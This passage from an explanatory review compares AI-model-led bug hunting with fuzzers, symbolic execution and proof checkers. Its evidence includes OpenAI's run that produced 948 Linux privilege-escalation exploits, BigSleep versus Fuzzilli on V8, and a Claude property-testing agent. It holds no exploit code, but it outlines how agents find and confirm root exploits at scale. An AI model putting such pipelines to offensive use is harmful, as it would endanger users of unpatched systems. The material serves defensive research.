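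The symbolic execution result is the clearest case of a classical component limiting a model. The model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. Symbolic engines often handle loops poorly because each pass can multiply the number of paths, and databases and decompressors contain many loops. The model also found fewer bugs with this setup than in plain code review (13 against 20), perhaps because it spent some effort preparing code for the engine.

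#### How far the result goes

The researchers counted a bug as found when a submitted input gave different results in the patched and unpatched programs. This is a good way to grade a benchmark, but it needs the patch, so it can't confirm an unknown bug.

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and got its score only after the run had ended. That limit is generous for a model that designs each input, but tight for a fuzzer, which can make 1,000 inputs in under a second and needs a good check to identify the ones that matter. With that many attempts, the model could also succeed by luck. Pogorelec notes that the researchers assumed a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant.

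Seventeen of the 21 bugs came from two projects, and all of them were already public. The researchers checked for memorization by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. In a separate round, they found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the eBPF verifier, the Rust compiler and Caliptra, an open-source security component for computer chips. Memorization is less likely to explain these discoveries.

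### Can a model write the missing oracle?

The fuzzer's poor score may be due more to its checks than to fuzzing itself. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) is a programmer's response to someone whose generic fuzzer had missed a logic bug in Rust's regular expression library. Given the pattern ".abb|b" and the text "zabb", an old version of the library returned "b" as the first match instead of "zabb". The generic fuzzer didn't report the bug because the library didn't crash.

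matklad wrote a small fuzzer for the library and found the bug, after first finding another one in the same version. The most important technique, in matklad's view, is to compare the program's answers with answers known to be right, for instance from a slower and simpler version of the same algorithm. matklad calls the evidence very weak, because the fuzzer's author knew which bug to look for. The second bug is somewhat better evidence. Interest in such checks is growing as memory-safe languages like Rust shift attention to logic bugs, and Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs*, presents a case study on building them for a web browser's site isolation, which keeps different websites apart.

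A model can also write the check. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent they built to do this for Python packages. The agent reads a function and its documentation, proposes a property that should always hold, and writes it as a test. Hypothesis, a testing tool without a language model, then generates many inputs, looking for one that breaks the property. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong.

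One of the bugs it found was in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The function numpy.random.wald draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive values. The model used this property to write a test that every sample is positive, and random testing then produced negative samples. The cause was a rounding problem in a subtraction. This counterexample would probably have been harder to find by reading the code alone.

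The agent could get the rule wrong. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports from more than 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. In one case, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using the Julian calendar. Such disputes are rare when a sanitizer reports an out-of-bounds write. With a logic bug, a failed test confirms only that the program broke the model's rule, and sometimes only the maintainers can decide whether the rule was correct.

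Ranking the reports by the model's scores helped a lot, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. So the zero for blind fuzzing in Anthropic's later experiment doesn't rule out finding logic bugs by combining models with random testing. The two success rates aren't comparable, though, because the Python work counted any bugs found across many packages, while the later experiment counted only 21 particular bugs.

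### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes the largest model-led search so far. In a single run, an unreleased cybersecurity model found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let a user with limited access become an administrator. Model use cost $1.2 million.

Leong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that discovery had two stages. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for promising targets, and analyst agents then read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. A static analyzer or a directed fuzzer might otherwise do these jobs.

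Models most likely led the search by reading code, since both discovery stages consist of agents and Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) mentions no fuzzer or static analyzer. A classical tool may still have helped, because a coding agent with command-line access can run a static analyzer or write a small fuzzer without anyone listing it as a stage of the pipeline.

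#### What confirmed the findings

Classical components clearly took part in confirmation. The triage stage tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer running a real copy of the kernel. Radar Digital gives the numbers:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 |

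About a quarter of the suspected flaws failed to reproduce. The 948 also passed a stricter test: for each one, an agent produced a program that gained administrator rights on a standard Linux system with its protections on. This is an unusually clear oracle because the program either gains those rights or doesn't. It also works for any kind of underlying flaw, so it can confirm some bugs that a memory sanitizer would not detect.

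OpenAI reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws by examining variants and the fixes they needed. Counting by fix avoids the worst of the overcounting that Klees and colleagues found in counts of crashing inputs. The count of 948 excludes hundreds of other real flaws that the agents reproduced.

People still review the reports before they go to the kernel's maintainers. After ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the vulnerabilities had fixes in the kernel, 43 more had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Kernel developers working independently made some of this progress.

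This run differs from earlier model-led searches mainly in confirming bugs automatically. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the coding agent Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the kernel. One was an overflow in the kernel's code for network file sharing that dated from 2003. But Carlini also had hundreds of possible bugs that he had not had time to validate, according to mathewsachin (2026), and these can't be counted as confirmed vulnerabilities, however many are real.

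#### What changed with a stronger model

In a similar run in July 2026, OpenAI used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many for 2.4 times the money, or about $1,280 each.

Extra spending alone probably doesn't explain the increase. At July's cost per flaw, October's budget would have paid for finding about 390 flaws, and each additional bug usually costs more to find than the last. The kernel had also received three more months of fixes. Still, comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the model's effect, because OpenAI may also have improved the instructions and the triage between July and October.

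Anthropic's experiment is a better-controlled comparison because it gave nine models the same bugs and the same method. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Most results in the C and Java experiments came from models of the same generation as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so those experiments may well underestimate what an agent could now find by itself.

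Neither comparison shows how many of these bugs a fuzzer would have found. To find out for the kernel, someone would have to run a kernel fuzzer such as Google's syzkaller on the same budget and check its crashes against the 948.

### A system without a fuzzer can still run code

"No fuzzer" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

At one extreme, the model only reads code, which can be enough to discover a serious bug. In 2025, Sean Heelan found a remotely exploitable flaw in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan stresses in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the model had no tools, so it could not compile the code or try an input. A model used this way can only report a suspected bug, and someone else has to confirm it.

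Bugs can be confirmed by reading code, and some projects still depend on this. In a program called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and Trail of Bits look for bugs in more than 30 open-source projects. OpenAI describes one pipeline that extracts patterns from old public vulnerabilities and has models search other code for the same mistakes. Specialized agents then judge the candidates, and the strongest go to security engineers, who confirm them by hand. Trail of Bits found models especially effective at this work, and the bottleneck moves to the people who confirm the bugs.

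Most of the stronger systems run the program. An agent might do this with a harness, a sanitizer and a debugger, or a virtual machine, without ever mutating an input at random. In the C experiment, FuzzingBrain V2 found far fewer bugs without its dynamic analysis tools than without its global fuzzer. Running the program lets an agent see where its input went wrong and correct it, instead of having to get everything right from reading the code alone.

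Formal verification is a third way to establish something about a program, without running it or relying on a person's judgment. Software checks a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The essential classical component here is the proof checker. Fuzzing could not have proved these properties, because it can show that a bug exists but never that none is left.

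These differences affect how to read results for "the model alone." Claude Code in the C experiment and the simple agent in the Java one could both run code, and may also have been able to run fuzzers. An agent's score with a debugger doesn't show how well the same model would do with only the source code.

### What does a fuzzer still find in V8?

The best recent check on whether models have made fuzzing unnecessary is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. It compares two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built to generate JavaScript programs. BigSleep is a model-based agent that reviews each day's code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

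Fuzzilli and BigSleep both look for bugs in newly added code, so they compete for roughly the same ones. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within a few hours, and BigSleep runs once a day. Both report through ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files reports. BigSleep therefore doesn't need a fuzzer for its search, but it does rely on running code.

The winner depends on what one counts. These are the figures for April to September 2026:

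| What is counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without duplicates or intended behavior | 45 | 37 |

The last row is the fairest because many of Fuzzilli's 178 reports were repeats. ClusterFuzz had failed to group them because their stack traces differed slightly. One report was opened and closed on the same day without any developer touching it, most likely because a fix for another report had already solved the problem.

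Counting only vulnerabilities also excludes some bugs that models are suited to finding. BigSleep initially reported many configuration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. These were real bugs but had little effect on security. A fuzzer that generates JavaScript and waits for a crash would be unlikely to find them.

#### Observed overlap

Groß found a 25% overlap between the bugs that the two systems reported. That is at most about 20 shared vulnerabilities, a quarter of the 82 in the last row, since other ways of calculating the percentage give a smaller number. Fuzzilli therefore reported at least 17 vulnerabilities that BigSleep did not, and BigSleep reported at least 25 that Fuzzilli did not.

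BigSleep may still have been able to find those 17. Once either system reports a bug, the developers fix it, so the slower system can appear to have missed a bug that it would have found a day or a week later. This comparison has the same weakness as first-finder credit, and Groß warns that it tends to underestimate the overlap.

#### Rediscovery experiments

A rediscovery experiment tests whether one system can find a vulnerability that the other reported, in code that still contains the flaw. If BigSleep can find a bug that Fuzzilli reported first, the bug counts as one that both can find, even if Fuzzilli found it faster. Project Zero ran such experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated the overlap at roughly 60%.

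That number is probably closer to what the two systems can do, but it could be wrong in either direction. A short test might miss a bug that the system would find with more time, which would make the overlap too low. The overlap would be too high if the model had seen some of the old bugs in its training data, or if the fuzzer had been improved after missing them. matklad recommends treating every bug that escapes a fuzzer as a flaw in the fuzzer, and changing the fuzzer to find that bug and related ones. A fuzzer maintained this way would do better on past bugs than on new ones.

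Even at 60%, about two in five vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the systems. Groß concludes that the approaches still complement each other and recommends that software makers use both.

Whether someone can drop the fuzzer depends on how many bugs it finds that the model can't, so the size of the overlap is not enough to decide. In FuzzingBrain V2, the two fuzzing stages overlapped on 53% of the bugs, close to the V8 figure, yet removing the global fuzzer lost only one bug. In V8, the number of bugs that the fuzzer finds and the model can't seems to be well above zero.

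### Is classical search becoming optional?

The case that fuzzers are optional rests mainly on how quickly models are improving. Blind code review went from one bug to 15 across the models Anthropic tested, and OpenAI's count in the kernel rose more than fivefold in three months. Models also found many vulnerabilities in the kernel and V8 despite years of earlier fuzzing. Fuzzing and symbolic execution contributed almost nothing to finding logic bugs. If models keep improving at this rate, the share of bugs that only a fuzzer can find should shrink, and may eventually be too small to justify a separate system.

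The main evidence on the other side comes from V8, a demanding test for both tools. Fuzzilli is a specialized fuzzer with a mature setup, much stronger than FuzzingBrain V2's global fuzzer, which may be why it still finds bugs that BigSleep doesn't. BigSleep had the advantage of being told which code had changed, as in an AIxCC delta scan, but still missed some vulnerabilities in that code. The result covers only one program and two tools, and a project with only a generic fuzzer might lose much less by switching it off.

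Models are also making fuzzers easier to build. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), an OpenAI security model set up a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib, a job that used to require scarce expertise. If an agent can do this whenever it doesn't find bugs by reading the code, the fuzzer becomes one of the agent's tools, and few people would have a reason to forbid its use.

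On current evidence, a model can lead the search and find many bugs without a fuzzer, and this seems to be the better approach for logic bugs. For memory bugs in a program like V8, dropping a good fuzzer would still mean missing some vulnerabilities, or at least finding them later. It is unclear whether finding those vulnerabilities is worth the money, because Groß could not usefully compare cost per bug. Google had done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but had not yet done the same for BigSleep, and it had tuned neither system to minimize cost per bug.
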